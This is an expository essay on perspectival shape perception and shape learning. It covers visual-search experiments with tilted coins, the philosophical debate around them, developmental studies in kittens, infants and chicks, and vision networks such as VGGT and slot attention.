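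Critics can ask why the covering shape should be an ellipse. If the viewer holds the paper parallel to the coin's face instead of square to her line of sight, the piece that just covers the coin is a circle. A relational theorist can answer by using angles instead of paper. From the viewer's place, a coin turned through 60 degrees spans half as large an angle from side to side as from top to bottom. That is a fact about the coin and the place, but it doesn't follow that the viewer is aware of it.

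Kevin Lande also thinks that vision is perspectival, but he attributes this to the structure of the visual representation, not to an elliptical property that the viewer sees in the coin. Similarly, a map with south at the top has a different layout from an ordinary map, although both assign the same locations to the towns.

Eric Schwitzgebel, A. D. Smith and Walter Hopp deny that a tilted coin looks elliptical. Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, quote Schwitzgebel's report that a tilted penny looks circular and "not elliptical at all, in any sense". Smith predicted that if he had to sort things by how they looked, he would put the tilted penny with round objects seen face-on, without having to think about it.

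These philosophers have to explain how anyone can draw a tilted coin correctly or say what outline it has. Robert Briscoe suggests that people imagine a flat surface that exactly hides the coin, and get the ellipse from the shape of that surface. When experimenters ask people to choose the outline of a tilted object, the answers are usually close to the right ellipse but somewhat too round. Henke and Weksler (2024), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, point out that such answers can't settle whether the coin looks elliptical, because both sides accept that people can work out the ellipse and report it.

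### A changed look and a shared look

The claim that a tilted coin looks different from a face-on coin is easily confused with a stronger one. Someone who thinks the tilted coin simply looks round can accept the first claim, because the coin also looks tilted. The stronger claim is that the tilted coin shares some aspect of its look with a face-on oval but not with a face-on coin. Morales and Firestone call this perspectival similarity.

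The philosopher Mohan Matthen shows how one could describe the change without mentioning an ellipse. White paper at sunset looks white, and the light on it looks red. A tilted coin might likewise look both round and tilted. This description fits the modest claim well, but it doesn't rule out the stronger one, since a round thing might still look more like an oval when tilted than when seen face-on.

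Husserl's problem requires only that a coin's appearance change as it tilts. If a coin looks round and turned away now, and round and facing the viewer a moment later, we still have to explain why the viewer takes both to be appearances of one coin. The stronger claim, that the tilted coin looks elliptical, matters more for Locke and the sense-datum theorists, who start from an ellipse and have to explain how we get from it to a round coin.

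### Looking for the oval

Until recently, philosophers argued about this mostly by reporting how coins looked to them. Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone wanted evidence that didn't depend on such reports, so in *Sustained representation of perspectival shape* (2020) they used visual search, a standard method that measures how quickly people find one thing among others. Morales explains the reasoning in *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory* with the example of a bookshelf. A red book is easy to find among green books and harder to find among orange ones, because red and orange look alike. If a tilted circle looks something like an oval, its presence should make a real oval harder to find.

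*Philosophy of Perception in the Psychologist's Laboratory* (Morales and Firestone, 2023) describes a task in which participants saw two "coins" on numbered pedestals, a true oval facing them and a true circle. They pressed a key to say which pedestal held the oval. On some trials the circle faced them, and on others it was turned in depth so that its outline was an ellipse. Participants took longer when the circle was tilted.

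Henke and Weksler report that people typically answered in about 500 to 550 milliseconds and got about 97 per cent of trials right. They also report that the tilted circle slowed responses by around 70 milliseconds. In an online discussion of Morales's essay, Weksler said the delay in the first experiment was 50 milliseconds. Either delay is a substantial part of a half-second response.

The slowing appeared in all nine experiments and in a tenth that the researchers published the following year. Several of them tested other explanations.

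| Experiment | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 2 | Varied height and width independently of shape |
| 3 | Examined the effects of rotation, unusual views, shininess and visible edges |
| 4 | Matched the proportions of the outlines, but not their shapes, in all conditions |
| 6 | Made people look for a full second before they could answer |
| 8 and 9 | Used real objects under good light |
| Follow-up | Put real objects at the distance where two eyes judge shape best |

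Other versions used moving coins, or squares and trapezoids in place of circles and ovals.

The real objects matter because the earlier experiments showed pictures of coins on a flat screen, where a "tilted circle" really is an ellipse of coloured light. In experiments 8 and 9, people had wooden shapes in front of them for nearly half an hour. Before the timed trials, every participant correctly said which shapes were round and which were oval. In experiment 9, they identified the oval correctly in 98.4 per cent of trials when it was beside a face-on circle and 97.2 per cent when it was beside a tilted one. So people nearly always knew which object was the oval, but the tilted circle still slowed them down.

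Nautilus' *This Vision Experiment Resolved a Centuries Old Philosophical Debate* quotes the researchers' conclusion that objects have a "remarkably persistent dual character", one shape "out there" and another "from here". The headline overstates the result, since Morales himself writes that the experiments can't settle the debate once and for all.

### Shading, edges and weaker cues

In 2022 Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge published a critique denying that the experiments supported any claim about perspective or the perception of shape. One of their objections was that people also made more errors with tilted circles, so the researchers could not treat the slowing as something that happens when people see the shapes correctly.

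Morales and Firestone reply that the lower accuracy supports their case. Slower responses are hard to interpret when people also become more accurate, since they may just be taking more care. Here people became both slower and less accurate, as one would expect if they were tempted to choose the tilted circle. The reply works, but it means the researchers can't say nobody was ever confused about the shapes.

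Burge and Burge also complained that tilting a coin changes more than its outline. The rim comes into view and the shading and highlights shift, so any of these changes might explain the result. But they also make the tilted coin look less like the oval, and someone who notices a rim can immediately rule the coin out. Extra differences should make the search quicker, so by themselves they don't explain why it is slower.

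Burge and Burge's objection about the reliability of cues is harder to answer. A viewer can distinguish the circle from the oval by outline alone when the circle faces her. But when their outlines match, she has to rely on shading, highlights and the visible edge, which Burge and Burge hold are weaker cues as a group. People respond more slowly when the information is poor. On this explanation, the tilted circle needn't look elliptical for its true shape to take longer to work out.

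Morales and Firestone object that Burge and Burge cite no evidence that the cues are weaker. They add that the one-second delay in one experiment gave people more than enough time to work out the shapes, and that the wooden coins gave them every normal cue to depth. The vision scientist Paul Linton had raised a similar worry about depth, which the follow-up experiment addressed by using the best viewing distance.

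The delay only partly supports this reply. By Weksler's figures, the slowing was 16 milliseconds with the delay, compared with 50 in the first experiment. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because people in the delayed version had probably found the oval before they were allowed to answer. Still, most of the effect seems to disappear when people have more time, as Burge and Burge's explanation predicts. The remaining 16 milliseconds are harder for them to explain. They could say that people who keep looking also keep working out the shape, and half an hour with the same wooden coins doesn't rule that out.

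Even if Burge and Burge are right about the cues, they must accept that the visual system uses the outline, because matching outlines could make the task harder only if people normally rely on the outline to do it. Their objection therefore concerns whether the ellipse is part of how the coin looks, and it does little to weaken the case that the ellipse is represented in some way.

Burge and Burge require that all simple features of the image match in such experiments before anyone can attribute a difference to something else. Morales and Firestone reply that nobody could study the perception of objects under that rule, because a display with an object must contain some edge or break that a display without one lacks. Researchers usually get round this problem by running several experiments with different weaknesses, and the ten versions of the coin task are a reasonable attempt to do so.

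### How far the two camps agree

Part of the dispute was about what a perspectival shape is. Burge and Burge thought the researchers were adding a new entity to the science of vision, between the coin and the image on the retina. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is a misreading, because a perspectival shape is a property of the coin, and an object's properties aren't additional things alongside it. Burge and Burge themselves accept "viewpoint-dependent relational properties", which Cheng and colleagues think are perspectival shapes under another name.

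One passage in the critique supports Morales and Firestone. Burge and Burge write that "we are commonly aware of some elliptical shape" when we look at a tilted dinner plate. They add that viewers sense this shape but don't perceive it, because in their theory perception is of the plate itself. Morales and Firestone are satisfied with this, since any awareness of an ellipse contradicts Schwitzgebel.

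So both camps think that vision involves both the true shape and the ellipse. Cheng and colleagues call this mixed view the live alternative to the view that perspectival shapes are not represented at all. They note that the camps may still differ over whether the viewer-dependent property is flat or three-dimensional. The camps also disagree about the data. One can believe that plates look elliptical in some sense and still think, as Burge and Burge do, that the search experiments give no evidence for it.

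### Whether anyone experiences the ellipse

Cheng and colleagues distinguish whether the visual system represents an ellipse from whether it does so consciously. Jonathan Cohen, who holds that people see both shapes, made the same distinction in his commentary on Morales's essay. A response time covers every step from light reaching the eye to the finger pressing the key, so the extra milliseconds could arise in vision or later, while the person is deciding. The delay shows that something in the person's mind matches the tilted circle with the oval, but not that she experiences the match.

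Henke and Weksler develop this into a rival explanation, using a common account that divides search into four stages. First, a person prepares by setting up a template of what she is looking for. In the second stage, called guidance, the visual system uses the template to pick out likely candidates across the whole scene at once. She then attends to the candidates one at a time, and finally identifies the target.

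Suppose that flat outlines guide attention. Someone looking for an oval would have her attention drawn towards ellipses. Only the oval is a candidate when the circle faces her, but both objects are when the circle is tilted, so she will sometimes check the circle first. If she does so half the time, and each wasted check takes 140 milliseconds, her average response slows by 70 milliseconds. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how little the explanation requires. On this account, she might never experience anything elliptical about the circle.

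Unconscious guidance of this kind does occur. In an experiment by Ulrich Ansorge and Odmar Neumann, the search display followed a brief cue so quickly that people didn't consciously see the cue. They still found the target about 70 milliseconds faster when the cue had been in the same place. The effect disappeared when new instructions made the cue irrelevant to the task, so it depended on what people were looking for. Morales had argued that his effect was too robust to be unconscious, because unconscious effects tend to be subtle. Ansorge and Neumann's result is good evidence against that argument, although their hidden cues were very different from a coin in plain view.

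Henke and Weksler also question whether slow search is a reliable sign of a similar look. Delvin Lindsey and colleagues had people search for a pale colour among white items and items of the full colour. People found pale red much faster than other pale colours, although they had rated every pale colour as equally similar to its full version. So search time can differ even when apparent similarity doesn't. Slow search may still indicate a similar look in the case of the coins, but one can't assume so.

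Henke and Weksler also don't think the one-second delay rules out unconscious guidance. As long as someone keeps looking at the coins, early vision keeps supplying flat outlines, and her attention can keep going to the wrong object. The delay also gives her time to imagine the ellipse in the way Briscoe describes.

Morales answers that finding a red book also involves plenty of unconscious processing, yet we still say that orange books get in the way because they look similar. But anyone can see that red resembles orange, so that resemblance can explain the slow search. People disagree about whether a tilted coin looks similar to an ellipse in the first place. Morales adds that participants may even feel that the trials with tilted circles are harder. They would then be reporting difficulty, though, and unconscious competition could also make a task feel difficult.

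Matthen gave another reason to doubt that the results require an elliptical appearance. He suggested that people compare shapes-seen-from-angles, and that a circle seen at an angle simply resembles an oval seen face-on. Cohen replied that the respect in which they resemble each other is their shared outline. Matthen objected that the circle and the oval would then be indistinguishable. Cohen answered that the visual system also represents true shape, so they can match in one respect and differ in another. By the end the two philosophers nearly agreed, though Matthen still did not want to define the resemblance by the geometry of projection.

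Further experiments could narrow the options. Henke and Weksler propose showing tilted coins too briefly for anyone to see them consciously. If these coins failed to distract people, while other unseen shapes did, the case for a conscious ellipse would be stronger. Morales and Firestone suggest a test of Lande's view against Noë's. When people glimpse a red square and a green triangle, they sometimes report a green square. If the ellipse is a feature that vision attributes to the coin, vision might sometimes attribute it to a neighbouring object in the same way. If the ellipse comes only from the structure of the representation, as Lande thinks, this probably wouldn't happen.

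Linton's recent work takes a very different direction from Schwitzgebel's. In *Experiential3D*, Linton (2025) uses four illusions to argue that many processes usually credited to three-dimensional vision belong to thought rather than perception. In a related paper, Linton (2025) adds a demonstration in which the surroundings of a coloured patch change. Viewers then interpret the patch differently, but Linton holds that it still looks the same. He concludes that people experience the colour at the retina and the depth they get from using two eyes, while constancy comes from their understanding of what they see.

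If Linton is right, it matters whether participants see pictures or wooden coins. Cheng and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that, on Linton's earlier account, people looking at a picture only infer its three-dimensional shapes. Participants in the screen experiments would then have seen an ellipse and judged it to be a circle, much as Locke thought. With real coins, using both eyes would let them see the tilt. But Linton's demonstration depends on viewers agreeing that the patch looks the same throughout, and researchers ran search experiments because people disagreed about how things look.

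The experiments make it likely that the visual system keeps using the coin's elliptical outline even when people know the coin is round. Henke and Weksler concede this, and that Morales and his colleagues may have been the first to establish it. The results count against any theory in which vision discards the outline once it has recovered the true shape. They don't refute Schwitzgebel, because his claim was about how the coin looks to him.

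### Two readings of Husserl's adumbrations

For Husserl, the tilted coin's look is an adumbration, or one-sided showing, of its roundness. On one reading, the adumbration is a figure in the flat visual field that he described in 1907. The tilted coin and the face-on oval would then put much the same figure in that field, so their looks would have something in common. The search experiments would support this reading if participants consciously saw an ellipse, but not if their search was guided unconsciously. In that case, a critic like Briscoe could say that the flat figure appears only when somebody imagines a surface in front of the coin.

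An adumbration can also be understood as the roundness itself, as it appears from one side. The viewer sees a round thing turned away from her and has no elliptical figure in her experience to interpret. This reading requires only that the coin's look changes, so slower search can't be evidence against it. It does change the account of what she anticipates as she walks round the coin. She expects the same round face to turn towards her, and she need not notice that its outline widens as a result, from 0.50 to 0.87 of its height.

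On either reading, the search times don't test whether Husserl's sensations exist. In his theory the sensations aren't elliptical and nobody sees them, so they are not the ellipse that Burge and Burge say we sense when we look at a dinner plate. A visual system could also match two outlines even if experience contained no uninterpreted sensations.

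## What is needed to learn an object's shape

People see a tilted coin as round, whether or not they also see an ellipse. Husserl, Helmholtz and Poincaré all thought the perceiver's own movement was central to how people come to see solid things. But movement also brings new views, and those views may be enough even if the learner gets them without moving. Perceivers may also start life with assumptions about objects, such as that a thing still exists when it is hidden. These explanations are compatible, but experimenters can partly separate them by depriving a learner of one factor and testing what it still learns.

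### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on movement. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked and pulled the apparatus round, while the other rode in it and saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

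Since both kittens in a pair had seen similar views, the views alone can't explain the difference. In 1970, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the "walking" eye and failed with the "riding" eye, which suggests that the passengers hadn't failed just because they were too timid or clumsy to react.

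A better explanation is that the passengers paid less attention to their surroundings. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues let passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens distinguished the deep side from the shallow one, whereas kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. Walking may therefore have helped mainly by giving the kittens a reason to look.

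None of these experiments tested shape. The cliff test shows whether an animal sees that one surface is further away than another and uses this to guide its feet. A kitten could fail it and still tell a ball from a box. The carousel experiment gives some support to O'Regan and Noë's view that seeing is partly a practical skill, but it doesn't show how kittens learn the shapes of objects.

Experiments on human adults are slightly more relevant. Mark Wexler reported in 2003 that people can see the same ambiguous moving pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own heads or somebody else moved them. This fits the example of the coin turning about a vertical axis, where felt movement can resolve the ambiguity. But Wexler's participants had been seeing solid things for years, so his result concerns how people use movement to interpret a view and doesn't show what they needed in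 order to learn an object's shape.

### Perceivers who cannot move

Poellner reads Husserl as claiming that perceiving a world requires being able to move. An obvious objection is that people with locked-in syndrome, who lose almost all voluntary movement except in their eyes and eyelids, still see solid things around them. A defender of Husserl can answer that they learned to see while they could still move.

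People born without arms and legs are a better test of learning, and they too recognise cups and chairs by sight. Their case counts against the claim that people must have walked round chairs and handled cups to learn to recognise them. However, they can move their eyes and heads, and other people carried them about and showed them things when they were children. So some movement between the eye and the object may still be necessary, and Gibson accepted that this movement could be passive.

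Some defenders of action-based theories count directing one's attention as activity. This accounts for the locked-in patient and fits Walk's results with kittens. But it gives up much of Husserl's idea, because "if I move so, it will look so" depended on movements that bring hidden sides into view, such as the back of a coin, and a shift of attention doesn't do that.

### What toddlers do with their hands

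Children who can use their hands are selective about the views they produce. Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026), in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, put head cameras on 90 children aged 12 to 38 months and gave them simple objects to explore, one at a time. In 37 per cent of the 3,664 images sampled from the videos, the object's longest axis was within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the child's line of sight, so the child saw the object at almost its full length. Random turning would produce such views 17 per cent of the time.

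If an object is turned at random, so that its axis is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that the axis lies within 10 degrees of the plane facing the viewer is sin 10°, or about 0.17. Within that range, the axis appears at least cos 10°, or 98 per cent, of its true length. The children therefore favoured something like Husserl's best appearance, in which a thing shows its real proportions. Marr and Nishihara had suggested that such views are especially useful for finding an object's main axis.

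The bias seems to arise because vision guides the hands, although an awkward grip sometimes gets in the way. In an earlier experiment that Pereira and colleagues cite, the bias was stronger when the object was inside a transparent sphere, which a child can hold equally well in any position. Grip may also affect what children see, since those who held an object in both hands saw it near full length in 40 per cent of images, compared with 32 per cent for one hand.

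It isn't clear how much the selected views help. In those views, the direction of an object's longest axis in the image had a correlation of 0.92 with the direction of the longest line through its outline. For random views the correlation was 0.90, so even a child who turned things aimlessly would get good information about the axis. Pereira and colleagues say they have not shown that the selected views improve learning. To test this, someone would have to control which views children or artificial networks receive and then compare what they learn.

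### Objects behind screens

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, meaning a few early principles on which later learning builds. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) reports a classic experiment. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the other, the screen swung through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event.

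Infants usually look longer at what is new, but here the impossible event contained the familiar 180-degree swing. Their longer looking at this event therefore suggests that they expected the hidden box to be there and to stop the screen. However, some infants may not have fully lost interest in the swing and may have looked longer because they preferred it.

*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) bears more directly on how perceivers take two appearances to be of one thing. Four-month-olds watched an object pass behind two narrow screens with a gap between them. In one version, it crossed the gap in plain view. In the other, an object went behind the first screen and one came out from behind the second, but nothing crossed the gap. The infants then saw displays with either one object or two. Their looking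 times indicated that they had taken the continuous movement to involve one object and the broken movement two. Changes of speed behind a single wide screen had no comparable effect.

The infants couldn't have relied on shape, because what came out looked just like what had gone in, so they seem to have used the path. This is evidence that infants count objects by continuity of movement at an age when they know little about particular things. It is weaker evidence that the principle is innate, because a four-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours watching things move. Spelke (1994) discusses a further difficulty in *Early knowledge of object motion*. Young infants typically don't search for a hidden object, even when they can perform the action that would retrieve it. Either they know about the object but can't yet use that knowledge to guide their hands, or their looking reflects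 something less than knowledge.

There is some evidence of an early bias in how infants compare shapes. *Perception of an object's global shape* reports that infants who had seen one unfamiliar object until they lost interest then classified other objects by their shape skeletons. A shape skeleton is the set of lines running through the middle of an object's parts, much like the axes in Marr and Nishihara's theory. The infants had seen only one example, so they probably already compared shapes this way before the experiment, though they could have learned to do so at home.

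### Chicks that saw one object

Newly hatched chicks can walk on their first day and grow up without a parent, so researchers can control everything they see, which is impossible with human infants. Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, used chicks to test what an animal can learn from its first object. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe the procedure in detail. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a computer-generated one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks become attached to such an object and stay near it, as they would with a hen.

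In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measured which the chick spent more time with. The objects appeared in 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new to the chick. The chicks recognised their object in the new ranges as well as the old one. They did so even when its new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did, so simple matching to remembered images would have led them to the wrong screen.

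The chicks didn't need to walk round the object either. It was a picture on a flat screen, so a chick that walked to one side only saw the same face from a sharper angle. New faces came into view only because the picture changed. A link between walking and seeing an object's hidden sides therefore can't be necessary for this kind of recognition, at least in chicks. Their movements may still have helped in other ways, since they could approach the screen and look at it from different places.

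Because the test used only two objects, the chicks might have told them apart by one distinctive feature. If so, they learned less about the object's shape than it seems. Bülthoff and colleagues raised the same objection to experiments with geons.

Other experiments show that chicks need little experience, but it has to be of the right kind. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* reports that many chicks succeeded after seeing just three images of an object, 15 degrees apart. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings performed at chance, even after looking at them for more than 100 hours. Pandey and colleagues also cite findings that chicks form distorted representations of objects that move too fast. Chicks seem ready to learn to see shape quickly from things that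 look and move roughly as real things do, but they don't hatch with a finished ability that any object will trigger.

The best evidence for a built-in assumption concerns the persistence of objects. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where hidden objects did not stay where they had disappeared. After seeing thousands of such events and no normal ones, the chicks still acted as if a hidden object was where it had gone out of sight. They could hardly have learned this from what they saw, which consistently contradicted it.

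### Networks in the chicks' chamber

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a chick must already know a lot about objects to learn to recognise one from so few angles. They did this by giving artificial networks similar experience. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, sent a simulated agent through it and recorded 10,000 images from the agent's position in each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They then trained five kinds of network on these images without labels for the objects.

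To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each one to tell the two objects apart. They used 11 ranges of views for training and the twelfth for testing. Depending on the network, the classifier was right between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifiers still did better than chance when trained on labelled images from only one range.

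Learning does not explain all of this performance, because untrained networks scored between 60.1 and 76.1 per cent. Their convolutional structure was useful before any training, though it reflects an assumption about images, not objects. Training still helped, raising one 10-layer network's score from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent. The classifier was also given labelled images of both objects, which no chick received.

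In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) used transformers, a more general kind of network without the convolutional structure. They trained the networks to give similar codes to video frames that occurred within about 300 milliseconds of each other, then tested them with 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Before training, the networks grouped the objects by colour. After training on videos from head cameras worn by adults, all but the smallest network grouped them by shape. Training on simulated views from a chick's chamber with a single object also produced grouping by shape, but not when the researchers restricted where the simulated agent could look or move.

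They conclude that a learner needs varied views more than varied objects. Infants' experience may suit this kind of learning. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that head cameras worn by infants record a few kinds of object again and again and most others rarely. In the first year, the three people who appear most often account for about 80 per cent of the faces.

The simulations also separate movement from the views it produces. A simulated agent moved through the chamber, but the network received only the recorded images and no information about the agent's movements. Movement could therefore affect what the network learned only by determining which images were recorded.

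Colour changes to the training images weaken the conclusion about shape. In the main experiments, the researchers randomly changed the colours in 80 per cent of the images and turned 20 per cent grey. This is standard practice, but it makes colour unreliable and so encourages a network to use shape. Pandey and colleagues address the problem by replacing these changes with a model of the human retina, which they say has a similar effect because of how the retina's rods and cones are distributed.

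### Learning from many cameras

The strongest case for learning from many views comes from a much larger network, the transformer described in *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It takes from one to hundreds of images of a scene and works out the scene's three-dimensional layout. During training, it received between 2 and 24 images of one scene at a time and had to produce four outputs.

| Training target | Output | Example with a coin on a table |
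|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, position and field of view for each image | The second picture is from 30 degrees further round |
| Depth | A distance for each pixel | The coin's near edge is closer than its far edge |
| Point map | Three coordinates for each pixel | A scratch on the coin has the same coordinates in both pictures |
| Tracks | The place of a chosen point in every image | Where the scratch appears in the second picture |

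Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of its errors, with the tracking error counting for only a twentieth as much as the others:

L = L_camera + L_depth + L_points + 0.05 L_track

VGGT first uses DINOv2, a network trained on single images, to convert small patches of each picture into vectors. It then processes these vectors through 24 pairs of layers. In each pair, one layer combines information from patches within the same picture, and the other combines information from patches across all the pictures. VGGT has no built-in concept of an object, in that no part of the network stands for one and no training target requires it to divide the scene into objects.

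Wang and colleagues call the point maps "viewpoint invariant" because every picture's points are in the same coordinate system. But this system is fixed to the first camera, so the description is still viewer-centred. All the points' coordinates would change if a different picture came first.

VGGT's point maps are more accurate when the network is also trained to estimate where each picture was taken from. When Wang and colleagues left out this camera target, the error in the point maps rose from 0.709 to 0.834. Leaving out depth raised it only to 0.727. The camera target is like kinaesthesis in that both concern where each view comes from. But VGGT has to work out the camera's movement from the pictures alone, which is closer to Gibson's account than to Husserl's.

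### Finding the odd one out

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares VGGT with people on a test of shape perception. Each trial had two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and one picture of a different object, and the task was to pick out the different object. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs and tables, and others were abstract shapes that nobody could have recognised. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online.

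VGGT wasn't built to answer such questions, so the researchers used a confidence value that it produces along with each estimate of depth. Leaving out a term for how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, training minimises

c × e − α ln c

where c is the confidence, e is the error in depth and α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, while low confidence has a cost of its own. For a given expected error, the best confidence is α ÷ e, so the network does best if it doubles its confidence when it can expect half the error. The researchers ran VGGT on each pair of pictures in a trial. They reasoned that two views of one object would contain matching points and so give higher confidence, and they chose as the odd one out the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence. They did no further training.

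The scores below range from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The last column gives the equivalent percentage of correct answers when choosing among three pictures.

| | Score | Equivalent correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| People | 78.9% | 85.9% |
| DINOv2 | 28.5% | 52.3% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. Bonnen and colleagues say theirs is the first model to match human accuracy on such tasks for arbitrary objects.

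The same trials also tended to be difficult for both VGGT and people. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how much VGGT's confidence in the matching pair exceeded its confidence in the others. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 92.5 per cent in the highest. The researchers also found the earliest layer of VGGT at which the right answer appeared and remained through all later layers. People took roughly 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer VGGT needed, and their times ranged from about 3.2 seconds on the group of trials they answered fastest to 4.2 seconds on the slowest.

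These are relationships between averages, which hide much of the variation from trial to trial. Average response time and average layer correlated at about 0.80, but at only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence. Bonnen and colleagues also point out that people move their eyes between the pictures, whereas VGGT processes each pair in a single pass. Response time and layer may be correlated because some trials are harder for any system, not because people and VGGT solve them in the same way.

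### What the comparison leaves open

The result seriously challenges the view that learning to compare shapes this well requires built-in assumptions about objects. Bonnen and colleagues take it to support the empiricist view that perception comes from general-purpose learning. It supports the view that such learning can work, but people might still compare shapes in a different way.

It also isn't clear that learning from many views was enough by itself. Bonnen and colleagues tested three other networks of the same general kind, including the newer Pi3, and none reached the human level. Something about VGGT's size, data or training targets must have mattered as well. Part of VGGT's advantage over DINOv2 could also come from processing pictures in pairs, since DINOv2 coded each picture separately.

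VGGT was trained with correct camera positions and depths, which no child receives as numbers. Children get related information from having two eyes, from balance and from touch, but Bonnen and colleagues accept that this doesn't match VGGT's training data perfectly. Some of VGGT's training labels also came from programs that reconstruct a static scene from several pictures. These labels introduced the assumption that things keep their shape, which Ullman's theorem needs, although nobody built it into the network. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT fails when things change shape substantially, so it could have trouble with a walking cat.

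VGGT never acted, in training or in the test. This is good evidence that a system can learn about shape without moving itself, but what the passengers in Held and Hein's carousel failed to do was use vision to guide their feet. A network that has only received pictures may have to learn that skill separately. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) takes this approach, using the already trained VGGT as the starting point for a system that controls a robot.

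The test is also only about whether two pictures show the same shape. If the pictures showed two identical chairs, one in each, VGGT's confidence should be as high as for a single chair, and a person in the experiment would rightly call them a match. As with two coins from the same mint, a match in shape doesn't show whether the pictures are of one lasting thing or two.

VGGT didn't have to learn that different pictures can show one thing, because all the pictures it received together in training came from the same scene, and the point maps identified which pixels showed the same point. The transformers in the simulated chick chamber had similar help from a rule that treated frames close together in time as belonging together. That rule resembles the continuity that Spelke's infants relied on when they took two objects to be present, even though the shapes were the same and only the path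 was broken. VGGT can't use this continuity because, apart from choosing the first picture as its reference, it ignores the order of the pictures.

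## How parts are grouped into objects

A viewer comparing two views of a coin has to know which parts of each view belong to the coin. To get the outlines with ratios of 0.5 and 0.87, somebody first had to separate the coin from the table. VGGT avoids this step because it matches points without dividing the scene into objects, but anyone who sees a coin has somehow grouped its rim, stamp and silver colour together. The binding problem is to explain how a perceiver joins the features or regions of one object and keeps them apart from those of others.

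Suppose a silver disc and a copper oval lie on a table. A system that records only which features are present would list silver, copper, round and oval, and it would make the same list for a copper disc beside a silver oval. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure what such a list leaves out. They define binding information as the information that a representation, Z, contains about which objects are present, O:

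I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone consults the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two pairs of coins are the only possibilities and are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. The list of features doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it contains no binding information. A record that the silver coin is round would reduce it to zero.

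People usually bind features without noticing. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) cites two signs that binding nevertheless takes work. People have trouble searching for a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, and patients with Balint's syndrome can perceive features but cannot bind them properly.

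Some computer scientists build artificial networks with a separate container for each object. Others think a general-purpose network learns to group patches by itself with suitable training.

### Slots that compete for an image

The best-known containers come from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is one of a small set of vectors, each meant to hold the description of one object. The method starts with a network that converts the image into a list of feature vectors, one for each small region. It then draws the starting values of the slots at random and compares every region with every slot:

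M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) ÷ √D

Here x_i holds the features of region i and s_j is slot j. The learned maps k and q convert both into vectors of the same length, D, so that their product measures how well they match. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

A_ij = exp(M_ij) ÷ Σ_l exp(M_il)

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each region's shares add up to 1. Slots compete in the sense that when one takes more of a region, the others get less. In ordinary attention the sum runs over the regions, so every slot could attend to the coin and none to the table.

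Each slot next takes an average of the regions' features, weighted by its shares:

u_j = Σ_i A_ij v(x_i) ÷ Σ_i A_ij

Here v is another learned map. A small recurrent network computes the slot's new value from its old value and u_j, and the cycle repeats. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

In an example with invented numbers, each region has a single feature, D is 1, and k, q and v leave the numbers unchanged. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.5. For a region with the value 2, the scores are 1 for slot A and −1 for slot B, so slot A's share is e ÷ (e + 1/e), or 88 per cent. To keep the arithmetic short, each slot takes the value of its weighted average.

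| Region | Feature | A's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the coin | 2 | 88% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Edge of the coin | 1 | 73% | 88% | 94% |
| Table beside the coin | −1 | 27% | 12% | 6% |
| Table further away | −2 | 12% | 2% | 0.5% |

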